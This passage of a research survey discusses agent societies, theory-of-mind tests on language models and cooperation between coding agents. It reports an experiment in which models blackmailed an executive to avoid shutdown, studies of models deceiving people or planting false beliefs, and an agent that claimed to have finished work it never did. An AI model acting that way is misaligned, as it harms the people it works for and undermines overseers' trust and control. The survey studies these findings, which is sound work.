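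Some of these mechanisms have worked in games. AlphaStar rivalled champion players of StarCraft II, a war game, after its developers trained it against several pools of opponents, each of which forced it to learn particular strategies. Another program reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, by combining such methods with a language model that negotiated. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concede that multi-agent algorithms still fail to compound innovations. Each mechanism has had only partial success, and they propose combining them all, letting some emerge and engineering others. This research plan supports only a weak form of the developmental claim, that a society, not necessarily a human one, is a promising route to general intelligence.

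### A society instead of a mind

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Giansiracusa (2026) suggests the same in *AI Colonies Are Coming*. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes Bratton and colleagues as saying that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. According to Neely's summary, Bratton and colleagues think that the intelligence of such a network lies mostly in the rules and procedures that connect its parts, and that good organisation can often make up for weaker models.

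Evans and colleagues describe how this might work. An agent with a hard problem copies itself and gives each copy part of the job. A copy that gets stuck does the same, and the groups dissolve when the work is finished. People would take part throughout. Institutions would keep order, since nobody could correct billions of agents one at a time. A courtroom, for example, works because everybody knows what a judge and an attorney do, whoever holds the post.

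Neely agrees that the work may be equally good whoever fills a role, but insists that a named person must still be accountable for the whole system. The courtroom example supports Neely on this point, since a judge who takes bribes personally goes to prison and someone else takes over the post.

How much extra agents help is an open question. Thousands of agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but we don't know whether a hundred would have found it in a year. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, thinks extra agents mainly help solve many problems sooner, while the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Naam also reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Those figures don't measure how well the agents were organised, so a believer in agent societies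 can reply that nobody has organised them properly yet. Evans and colleagues make a similar point. Social scientists have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and disagreement affect a group's results, and almost none of that work has been applied to AI reasoning.

### Voices inside one model

Evans and colleagues also claim that a single model already contains a society. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that the text a reasoning model writes before it answers resembles a conversation among people who question and contradict one another. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on that study.

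The team gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary chat models. All of these models are now old. Gemini 2.5 Pro read their reasoning and counted questions that the text went on to answer, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations. After adjusting for length, the team found that R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain an answered question than that of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. While rewriting a sentence in one task, R1 objected to its own draft: "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original." V3 offered suggestions and hardly argued with them.

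Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversational style helps by studying a smaller model derived from R1. They found a feature, a pattern in the network's activity, that appears with words such as "Oh!" in conversation. They then had the model play Countdown, a game in which you combine given numbers to reach a target. (For example, you can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Artificially strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

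This is good evidence that the feature matters, but weaker evidence that conversation does. When Kim and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy was only about four points higher than when they strengthened random features of other kinds. Most of the doubling therefore seems to come from this one feature, and surprise might help simply by making the model stop and check. The model did check its results much more often, but Kim and colleagues estimated in a statistical analysis that checking and similar habits accounted for less than a quarter of the gain.

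They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common though neither was rewarded. In another experiment, models first studied solutions to the same problems, written either as a dialogue or as a monologue. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model that had studied dialogues got 38% right, and the one that had studied monologues got 28%. The gap was larger for a small Llama model later in training, at 40% against 18%. However, a Qwen model that had studied neither eventually caught up with the one that had studied dialogues.

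The categories are broad. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, so a person rechecking a sum alone would meet the definition. Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of real debates, and it estimated the number of speakers well. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show whether Gemini would also count several speakers in the notes of one person arguing with herself. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or a single mind simulating a discussion. In either case, all the voices come from the same weights and draw on the same training data.

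Evans and colleagues call the growth of these habits spontaneous, and say that models are rediscovering under pressure that reasoning is a social process. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step, through the training of many open models. In 18 cases the starting model almost never used the word. Reinforcement learning raised these models' accuracy on a mathematics test by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 the word stayed almost absent. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4% while it wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. "Hmm" and "hold on" did not take its place. The habit usually came from training text that contained written-out reasoning.

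A model could question itself without using this one word, but the word is the most familiar sign of an inner debate, and these models became far better at mathematics without picking it up. Kou and colleagues also found that AI judges can report the opposite of the trend that human labellers see. This is a concern for any study that relies on an AI judge, although Kim and colleagues compared Gemini's counts with a human rater's and found reasonable agreement.

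### The model as a library or a market

If models get even their habit of writing "wait" from us, perhaps we should stop thinking of them as minds. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered.

A market price is one example. If a frost kills half the coffee crop, the price rises, and a café owner who never heard about the frost orders less. The price leaves out nearly everything about the frost except what the café owner needs. Government statistics similarly summarize a population, and Farrell and colleagues think that a large model does the same for text and pictures. On their view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's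 answers. They argue that this feels like talking to someone because people have always passed on information through invented characters, such as Peter Rabbit, and they see the chatbot as a successor to those characters.

Gopnik has also told this as a folk tale. In the original, hungry travellers promise a village soup made from stones, and the villagers improve it with their own vegetables. In the version quoted in *Involuntary Stone Soup AI* (2025), tech executives promise artificial general intelligence from a magic algorithm, then say that users' text and images would make it even better. The blogger who quotes it likes the story but objects that the companies took the material without asking. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) uses the soup story and two others, about a digital child and a golem, the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend, to explain what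 AI still can't do.

The argument depends on the difference between passing on what people know and discovering something new. Farrell and colleagues say that people and other animals perceive a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and invent new goals. Cultural technologies, such as libraries, spread the results. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write. They don't expect scaling to turn a language model into an agent, because a larger model would still be a cultural technology. They also expect models to be least accurate in rare or new situations, because training rewards being right on average. They accept that some artificial system might one day make discoveries for itself, since brains do.

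Farrell and colleagues' description suited the chatbots of 2024 better than it suits agents. The models in TasteVal designed experiments, which a card catalogue cannot do, and the proofs that models produced in the autumn were not already in any library. So some systems built on language models can now discover things, at least where the answer can be checked. Farrell and colleagues could reply that people chose those problems and built the programs that checked the answers. That is a fair point about who sets the goals, but it is no longer a reason to deny that models can make discoveries.

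If an accounting system can be more intelligent than its scribe, then calling a model a kind of bureaucracy doesn't show that the model lacks intelligence. It may show only that the intelligence belongs to the whole arrangement, including its people.

### Who belongs to the system

That makes it important to decide where the system ends. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that definitions of AGI present choices about values as technical ones, and they want more people to have a say in what future machine intelligence is for. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser notes that the term's meaning has changed since it spread beyond the technical literature.

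If general intelligence is defined as matching people, it is hard to decide whether a society of agents has it. Evans and colleagues expect people to work inside these systems. If those people count as part of the system, a well-run hospital may already be a general intelligence, but if they don't, the machines get credit for work that raters, programmers and nurses did. The definition also doesn't specify how many people the agents should be compared with, and ten thousand agents that outperform one mathematician may not outperform ten thousand mathematicians.

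AGI is still a meaningful term even though its definition involves values. Definitions of health involve values too, and doctors still measure blood pressure. But a company that announces AGI should say which people it counted, and readers should check whether the work of humans in the loop was counted as the machine's.

### What copies can offer one another

Both camps agree that a model can learn only so much from a fixed record. The algorithm that couldn't foresee the double-slit experiment and Farrell and colleagues' library illustrate much the same limit. The camps disagree about what happens when models start working with one another. Human groups contain people who differ, have something to lose, and get corrected when they are wrong. Copies of similar models may lack these differences, stakes and corrections.

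Differences matter because they stop people from making the same mistakes. Suppose eleven advisers are each right 70% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If they are copies that fail on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one adviser alone. The models given Collins and Thorne's Monty Hall puzzle would have voted unanimously and missed the point. Farrell and colleagues suggest building "society-like" groups from different models that encode different perspectives, which is better than asking one model to play several roles.

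Copies of a model can also come to differ through experience. If one agent works with a laboratory's instruments and another handles its customers' complaints, after a month each will have notes that the other needs.

Training can imitate having something to lose. A gazelle that loses a race dies. An agent that loses a game feels nothing, but losing during training changes its weights, which is enough to drive an arms race. The pressure stops when developers fix the weights, unless they keep choosing which agents to copy. Someone also has to decide what counts as losing, which natural selection did not require, and a society of agents will get good at whatever its scoring rewards.

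Correction is the hardest of the three. The rules of a game determine who won, and a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid. Agents can't change either result by arguing. Where nothing outside the group settles the matter, agents have only one another's opinions, and a copy of an agent is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself. If the agents then train on what they have approved, unusual ideas will disappear first.

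The best argument for the social path is that it has worked on a small scale. In the 1990s a backgammon program reached master level by playing against itself, so a learner can improve even against an opponent identical to itself. Supporters can add that large advances in human ability did not require better brains each time, because better organisation was enough.

Defenders of the technology view can answer that backgammon has a board and dice. Human groups likewise got their surprises from weather, disease and strangers, whereas a society of agents that mostly reads the internet and its own messages keeps recombining the same material. This is the stronger argument against agents that only talk, and it weakens as agents get instruments, money and customers. An experiment could distinguish between the two views by giving a group of agents a laboratory for a year, giving a single agent the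 same laboratory and computing power, and measuring whether the group's later discoveries build on its earlier ones more than the single agent's do.

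## Whether models understand other minds

Nobody has run that experiment. Theory of mind is much easier to test, and researchers have tested it many times. They still disagree about whether a model that predicts Sally will look in the basket is tracking her belief or recognising a famous story.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 did about as well on false-belief tests as six-year-old children. He suggested that the ability had emerged by itself as models got better at language. Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to the stories used in these tests. In one of the originals, a woman reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

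In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests. According to Tiehen, the best models did at least as well as people on everything except recognising a faux pas, such as telling a friend that you dislike the curtains she has just bought. Another team found that GPT-4 answered 93% of questions about beliefs nested six deep correctly, compared with 82% for adults.

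These results did not settle whether models understand other minds. Ullman had tested GPT-3.5, the newest model of the time, but GPT-4 came out soon afterwards, and GPT-3.5's mistakes were little evidence of how GPT-4 would do. But a model that passes a test designed for children may not show the same ability as a child who passes, because the child has not read thousands of pages about the test.

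### What a stricter test has to show

If you understand why Sally goes to the basket, you can also reason backwards from what she does. If she goes straight to the box, you will guess that somebody told her about the move. You can apply the same understanding to a colleague who is looking for a file that someone has moved. And if you want Sally to find her marble, you know to tell her where it is. A system with theory of mind in the strict sense should do all of this with one set of ideas about how beliefs and desires lead to action.

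Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that without one the field has been "shooting in the dark". One of Cuzzolin's principles is that a theory of mind must keep changing with experience, as a person's does throughout life. A model with fixed weights can meet that condition only through its notes and the current conversation. Cuzzolin also wants a machine to explain why people act as they do, since a program that only extrapolates from common behaviour will probably fail in rare situations.

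### Apples, oranges and action films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, John Muchovej and colleagues at Yale tested GPT-4o against the strict definition by examining whether it had any single theory of how minds work, even one unlike ours.

In their first study, Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two containers a man called Jason would open. Jason stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away in the opposite corner. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he may dislike one of the fruits. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to each answer.

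Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing but the fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something better. The box is therefore the right answer about 85% of the time, and a program could score well by always choosing it. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a formal model that combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, and less well with simpler models that omitted some of these factors, so GPT-4o was not ignoring Jason's mind.

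The second study moved the problem to a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the visitor may dislike one of the genres. If GPT-4o had a single theory of mind, its answers about fruit should have predicted its answers about films. The correlation was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. The team also described what the person did and asked GPT-4o what the person believed or wanted. The correlation between the fruit and film answers was 0.78 for beliefs, but only 0.18 for desires.

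The two worlds are less alike than the study assumes. Someone who hates oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who hates romance can't watch only the action half of an action romance, and might sensibly wait for the pure action film. A predictor who allowed for this and was otherwise perfect would show a correlation of roughly 0.8 between the worlds. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 is still low, but it is closer to that of a perfect predictor than it appears.

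The third study avoids this problem because it stays within one world at a time. Suppose Jason walks to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he dislikes oranges and thinks the box is full of them. It should then predict that someone with that belief and dislike will walk to the basket. Muchovej and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's inferences and predictions were consistent in this way. In both worlds, the agreement between them fell short of the near-perfect level that a single theory would produce.

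This is good evidence that GPT-4o lacked a theory of mind in the strict sense. But Muchovej and colleagues tested only that model, in November 2024, and it came out before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The team also compared it with formal models rather than people, so we don't know how consistent people would be.

### Can a reader learn what causes what?

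Muchovej and colleagues think models struggle to recover causes from statistical patterns, so they expected other models to fail too. Tiehen goes further and argues that no amount of ordinary training would help.

His main example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, which show that between 1600 and 1836 rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that a long drought tends to end in rain and also leads people to pray. But the records would also fit the explanation that prayer brings rain. To tell the two apart, someone would have to intervene by praying when there was no drought and seeing whether it rained.

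The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes P(rain | prayer), the probability of rain when you observe that people have prayed, from P(rain | do(prayer)), the probability when you make them pray. He holds that observational data can never settle the second unless you start with some assumptions about causes. Tiehen argues that language models start with no such assumptions and learn only from observational data, so they can't learn what causes what. He concludes that they can't have a theory of mind, because that is a theory about causes, such as beliefs and desires causing actions.

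He explains the models' test scores by pointing out that text puts mental states into words. If you see Joanna crying, you have to infer her pain, but in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain" the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying". A model can learn which words go together without any idea of a hidden cause.

Tiehen starts from Pearl's view of deep learning, which he says some researchers dispute. This premise is the weakest part of his argument. Pearl's result concerns data from passive observation, but text also includes reports of experiments, repair manuals, and the economists' own explanation of the rain in Murcia. Someone who has never prayed for rain can learn from that explanation that prayer doesn't bring it. Tiehen could reply that a reader must already grasp causation to understand the explanation. That may be true, but it is a claim about understanding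 that Pearl's mathematics doesn't establish.

Later training also involves intervention. When a model changes a line of code and then gets the test results, it collects data of Pearl's second kind. The models in TasteVal also designed machine learning experiments more efficiently than experts did, which would be very hard without some grasp of what causes what.

The argument also assumes that people understand one another by using a theory. On a rival account, simulation theory, you predict what Sally will do by imagining yourself in her place. Tiehen sets this account aside, but if it is right, a system might understand Sally without any theory about beliefs.

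Unlike many sceptics, Tiehen says what would count against his view. He expects a model that understood people to use that understanding all the time to get what it wants, by pleading, bargaining, lying and threatening. Regular lies or blackmail would impress him far more than any test score. He grants that an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in which models appear to deceive people on purpose, may be relevant. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email, and many of them tried to blackmail an executive who was about to shut them down. Anthropic had designed the story to leave the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so this isn't the regular behaviour that Tiehen asks for. But the rarity of such behaviour in ordinary use is also weak evidence that models don't understand people, because a model could understand people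 and want nothing from them, and developers train models not to make threats.

### Making Olivia believe something false

If models don't understand what causes beliefs, they should be bad at causing them. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* by putting the model in Anne's place. The model has to arrange a scene so that the characters end up with particular beliefs, without persuading them through conversation. It can send people in and out of rooms, move objects and change things such as the temperature of a minibar. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, it could bring her in while the machine is there, send her out, and then move the machine to the lobby. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or up to three goals that must all be met at the end.

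Six models attempted 600 tasks each, set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people recruited online, who had all first passed two easy tasks, split the same 600 tasks and used a click-and-drag display. The models also read ready-made stories that led to the same beliefs, and passed a story only if they answered every question about it correctly. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. It leaves out two older Claude models, which together succeeded in acting only once.

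| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

GPT-5 was the only model to score higher than people, who scored higher than Sonnet 4.5. Ranked by their answers to the questions, these four models would be in the opposite order, though the differences in those scores are small. GPT-5 succeeded in 74 tasks where it had got a question wrong. A test made up only of questions would therefore have missed the largest difference between these models. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may have made them better at tasks that call for action.

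The characters in these scenes go where the model sends them and have no plans of their own, so a model could succeed by keeping a list of who has seen what. But that is also most of what a child must do to pass the Sally-Anne test. And a model that chooses actions to produce particular beliefs is doing more than tracking which words occur near "believes".

Slater and colleagues also found that GPT-5's success varied more across settings than people's did, which could mean that it relies on familiar associations. The evidence for this is thin, because each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks and chance alone could produce a spread as large as GPT-5's.

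### A tailor, a surgeon and a bicycle

Unlike Olivia, who never thinks about what the model is doing, each player in a game from *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) has to think about what the other is thinking. Two copies of a model try to pick the same word from a list without communicating. For example, one might play a tailor and the other a surgeon, with the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". They need a Schelling point, a choice that each expects the other to make too.

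If both players know each other's jobs, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both. If the tailor knows the surgeon's job but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's, the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, so the tailor should pick "scalpel". The surgeon knows that the other player is aware of the surgeon's job, and should pick "scalpel" too. If neither knows the other's job, Rocca and colleagues expect both to pick "bicycle", the only word unconnected with either.

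Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the expected word almost every time, whether both players knew each other's jobs or only one did. Most of the other models were much smaller, and they typically reached it in 20% to 30% of games when only one player knew. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16. The informed player usually failed to allow for the other's ignorance. Some models correctly described what each player knew but then chose the wrong word.

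When neither player knew, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that hint. It isn't clear that this is a failure of theory of mind. A surgeon who sees "fabric" on the list might guess that the other player works with cloth, and choose "stitches" after all. Rocca and colleagues call their work, which used only ten pairs of jobs, a pilot study. They have not yet tried the game on people, and if people don't settle on "bicycle" either, the models' choices were not mistakes.

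### Opponents who learn your habits

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 251 people. ("Mentalization" roughly means theory of mind.) In one game, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that learned the player's habits and also considered what the player would expect of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's average payoff over 150 rounds was 0.545 and GPT-5's was 0.533, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.371. It shirked about 95% of the time, and the program learned to anticipate this.

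When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing, its payoff rose to 0.556. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, but the same prompt also raised the payoffs of DeepSeek, whose predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the models becoming harder to predict, rather than from predicting the employer better.

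The other game was rock, paper, scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead about the other player. As the programs reasoned further ahead, people's results got slightly worse and DeepSeek's got much worse. GPT-5's results improved, and it did better than people against every program. It adapted to an opponent within 40 rounds with no change to its weights, so it met at least part of Cuzzolin's requirement that a theory of mind learn from experience.

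GPT-5 had some advantages over people. It could see the last ten rounds, which people had to remember, and it had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose. Its opponents also followed fixed rules, which a player can work out from a series of moves without thinking about anyone's mind.

### Knowing what Mary believes, and using it

In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues published SimpleToM, a test that includes a story about Mary, who is about to buy crisps without knowing they are mouldy. Most models correctly answered that she didn't know about the mould. But when asked what she would do next, they often failed to apply this and predicted that she would report the mould rather than pay.

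GPT-5 showed no such gap on Slater and colleagues' tasks. The gap is still wide in the reported results of two other benchmarks from 2026, but both sets of results need careful interpretation.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations in which people gave counselling or emotional support, or asked for donations. After reading part of a conversation, most of the models could identify what a speaker believed, wanted or felt at least 80% of the time. In a second task, the models saw only a description of the speaker's state of mind and had to choose the right continuation from four. Guessing would score 25%, and most models scored about that or lower, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%.

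The second task requires predicting a conversation without knowing what it is about, which people seldom have to do. People found it hard too, and the human checkers disagreed so often that Yadav and colleagues kept only 54% of the questions. A professional counsellor and one of the researchers then got almost everything right, but on a sample of just 20. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how models would do in ordinary conversation. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 83% is more informative, since it seems unlikely that a model could score that high by luck.

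*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent knows something the others don't, can enter only certain rooms, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet a bowl belongs in, while only another can enter the room with that cabinet. The researchers first checked that agents could finish each task when all of them knew everything, so later failures should come mainly from mishandling who knows what. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three attempts. About 5% of individual attempts succeeded, but the models passed 45% of the tests that asked what another agent knew.

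Much of that gap comes from how the team made the tasks. A program wrote them from examples, most of which GPT-5.4 and two other models had failed. The examples for the hard set included a higher proportion of failures. Selecting tasks on which models act badly makes them look worse at acting than at answering. The gap disappears in the standard set, where the seven models on average completed 19% of attempts and passed 19% of the belief tests. Both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering in that set.

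Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor handling of what each agent knew. In one case, the only agent that knew the right table first messaged an agent it couldn't reach, then sent irrelevant information to the one it could reach. In another, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the agents who needed to know. These tasks have no human score, but most people would at least realise that a colleague needs to be told which table to use.

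The gap that SimpleToM found no longer appears in every model. The best models can use other people's beliefs when the scene is small and the prompt states the goal. They are much less reliable when they must work out for themselves, over many steps, who needs to be told what.

### Beliefs inside the network

These tests all judge models by their output, but researchers have also looked for beliefs inside the network. In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models as they read false-belief stories. The classifiers could tell whether a character's belief was true or false, separately from what the model had read was true. When the researchers altered the activity that carried this information, the models' performance on belief questions greatly changed.

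Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the process in more detail in 2025, using a version of Llama 3. In their stories, two characters each change something and may or may not see what the other does. They found that the model records whether one character can see the other and later uses that record to look up what the first character would know. When they copied the relevant activity from one story into another, the model's answers changed as their account predicted.

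This counts against Tiehen's explanation of the test scores, because the model's answers depend on a record of who can see whom that does not appear as a word in the text. Sohail and colleagues cite related work in which larger models devoted a larger share of their internal activity to another person's perspective. *CoSToM* tries to use such findings to improve models' theory of mind by steering their internal activity.

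But the stories in these experiments are short and similar, so they don't show whether the network uses the same machinery for coffee machines, film festivals and office quarrels, as a single theory of mind would require. Outside researchers also can't inspect the internals of the most capable closed models.

### What would change minds

Newer models are clearly better at planning how to give others particular beliefs. Claude 3 Haiku brought about the right beliefs in one of 440 false-belief tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 350 of them. The best models also seem able to allow for what another player doesn't know, though only Gemini 3.1 Pro has done this in Rocca and colleagues' game. Neither result could come from memorising the answer to the classic Sally-Anne test of false belief.

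Models are still weak at passing on the right information without being told to, and at doing so reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro's trouble with the bicycle may be another weakness, depending on what people do. All the models in these experiments now have successors, which may do better.

Nobody seems to have repeated Muchovej and colleagues' consistency test on a newer model, and the result could count against either side. Suppose a model that is better than people at planting beliefs makes predictions about Jason that don't fit its own explanations of him, while people's predictions do fit theirs. The model would then have great social skill without a theory of mind in the strict sense, and we should expect it to fail in unfamiliar situations. Those who credit models with understanding could no longer blame the inconsistency on the use of an old model.

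If the model's answers were consistent across fruit, films and several settings its developers had never seen, sceptics would need to identify the shortcut that produced them and predict where it would fail. Their position would be even harder to defend if changing one part of the network altered the model's answers about beliefs in all those settings. Tiehen might still say that the model had only learned how words go together, but it would no longer be clear what a theory of mind could add to that.

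Either result would matter less for the performance claim, which depends on whether models can do the work reliably, and the agents in the simulated house could not. The prompts for the fruit and film tests are public, and giving them to a current model and to forty people would cost little.

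## Whether models can make and keep commitments with others

The agent that opened the fridge and told nobody may not have inferred that its teammates needed to know. Or it may have inferred this but not treated telling them as part of its task. A good partner has to act on what the other needs, even when it would be easier to stop.

### What partners owe each other

In an example from Margaret Gilbert, Jack and Sue openly agree to walk together. After that, neither may withdraw without the other's consent, and each may demand that the other keep up. The agreement is useful because it holds even if one of them stops wanting to walk. Sue can leave her map at home and rely on Jack's without repeatedly checking whether he still wants to go.

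Michael Tomasello calls the underlying ability *shared intentionality*. Partners who have it form a goal they think of as "ours", attend to the same things, and understand both roles well enough to help with either. He thinks it is a large part of what sets young children apart from other apes.

Children seem to grasp the obligations of a joint commitment early. In *Young children's understanding of joint commitments* (2009), Maria Gräfenhain, Tomasello and two colleagues had an adult either agree with a child to play a game together or join in uninvited, and then stop playing. Three-year-olds were more likely to wait for the adult or try to bring her back if they had agreed to play together, but two-year-olds reacted much the same in both cases. In a second experiment, the researchers tempted three- and four-year-olds away from the game. Children who had agreed to play with the adult were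 more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by looking at her or handing her the toy.

Gilbert's account and the children's behaviour suggest four signs of commitment in a machine. A committed partner persists when something better turns up, warns the other before stopping, helps when the other gets stuck, and repairs the damage after letting the other down. A system could show all four without owing anyone anything, but a colleague would need it to show them, so they are directly relevant to the performance claim.

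### Two programmers and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents could work on the same program. Each agent had to add a different feature in a private copy of the code and could communicate with its partner only by message. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features. They had checked that the features could coexist, though most pairs required changes to overlapping code.

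Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. The extra effort of dividing a job doesn't explain the gap. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while pairs of agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could write its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

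The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages helped them avoid editing the same lines, but made no significant difference to how often they succeeded. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit, but never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures by hand. In 42%, an agent disregarded what its partner had clearly said it was doing. In 26%, the agents failed to exchange information they needed, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. The other 32% were failures of commitment. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished. Its partner relied on the check, but the merged code didn't contain it. Unlike a child who hands back a toy to end a game, the agent gave its partner no sign that it had dropped the commitment. There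 were only 16 commitment failures, though, and they include pairs that never made an agreement definite enough to check.

Some successful pairs made very specific promises, with one agent proposing which lines each should edit and the other explicitly accepting. These exchanges were rare, but they are close to the one in which Jack asks to join Sue and she says yes.

Newer agents do better. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 55.5% of the same tasks as one agent, 50.5% as a pair, and 61.8% as a team with a lead. The newer pairs could also share work through git, the standard tool for combining code, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone. Du and colleagues judged 183 of the tasks to be faulty, often because the tests required something that the instructions didn't specify. Without those tasks, the three scores rise to 66.3%, 59.1% and 74.4%.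 The pair still scored lower than the single agent, but by much less than half. On 47 of the sound tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 still showed the old pattern, succeeding 26 times alone and 13 times as a pair.

### Teams in which nobody checks

People in groups often leave a problem for someone else to deal with, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) looked for it in teams of Claude agents. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

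No program could meet both the safety and cost goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 patients brings the average cost to (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

Single agents put more weight on safety than teams did. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But more capable models didn't always have worse teams. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

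In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. A similar arrangement with an ethics lead also worked best for Opus 4.1 teams writing consulting proposals,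 some for clients with unethical aims.

The teams did badly at helping a partner, but people do too, and research on diffusion of responsibility began with human bystanders who failed to help. The programmers also had a reasonable excuse, because the manager had assigned each of them one part, and an agent that rewrites other people's work uninvited can also cause harm.

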